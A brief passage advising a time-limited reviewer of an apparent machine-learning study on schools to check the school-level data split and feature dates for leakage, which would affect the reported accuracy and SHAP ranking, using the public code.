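A reviewer with only an hour should first check how the schools were separated and the dates of the features. Leakage in either would undermine both the reported accuracy and the SHAP ranking. The reviewer can check this without the confidential records, because the order of the steps is visible in the public code.
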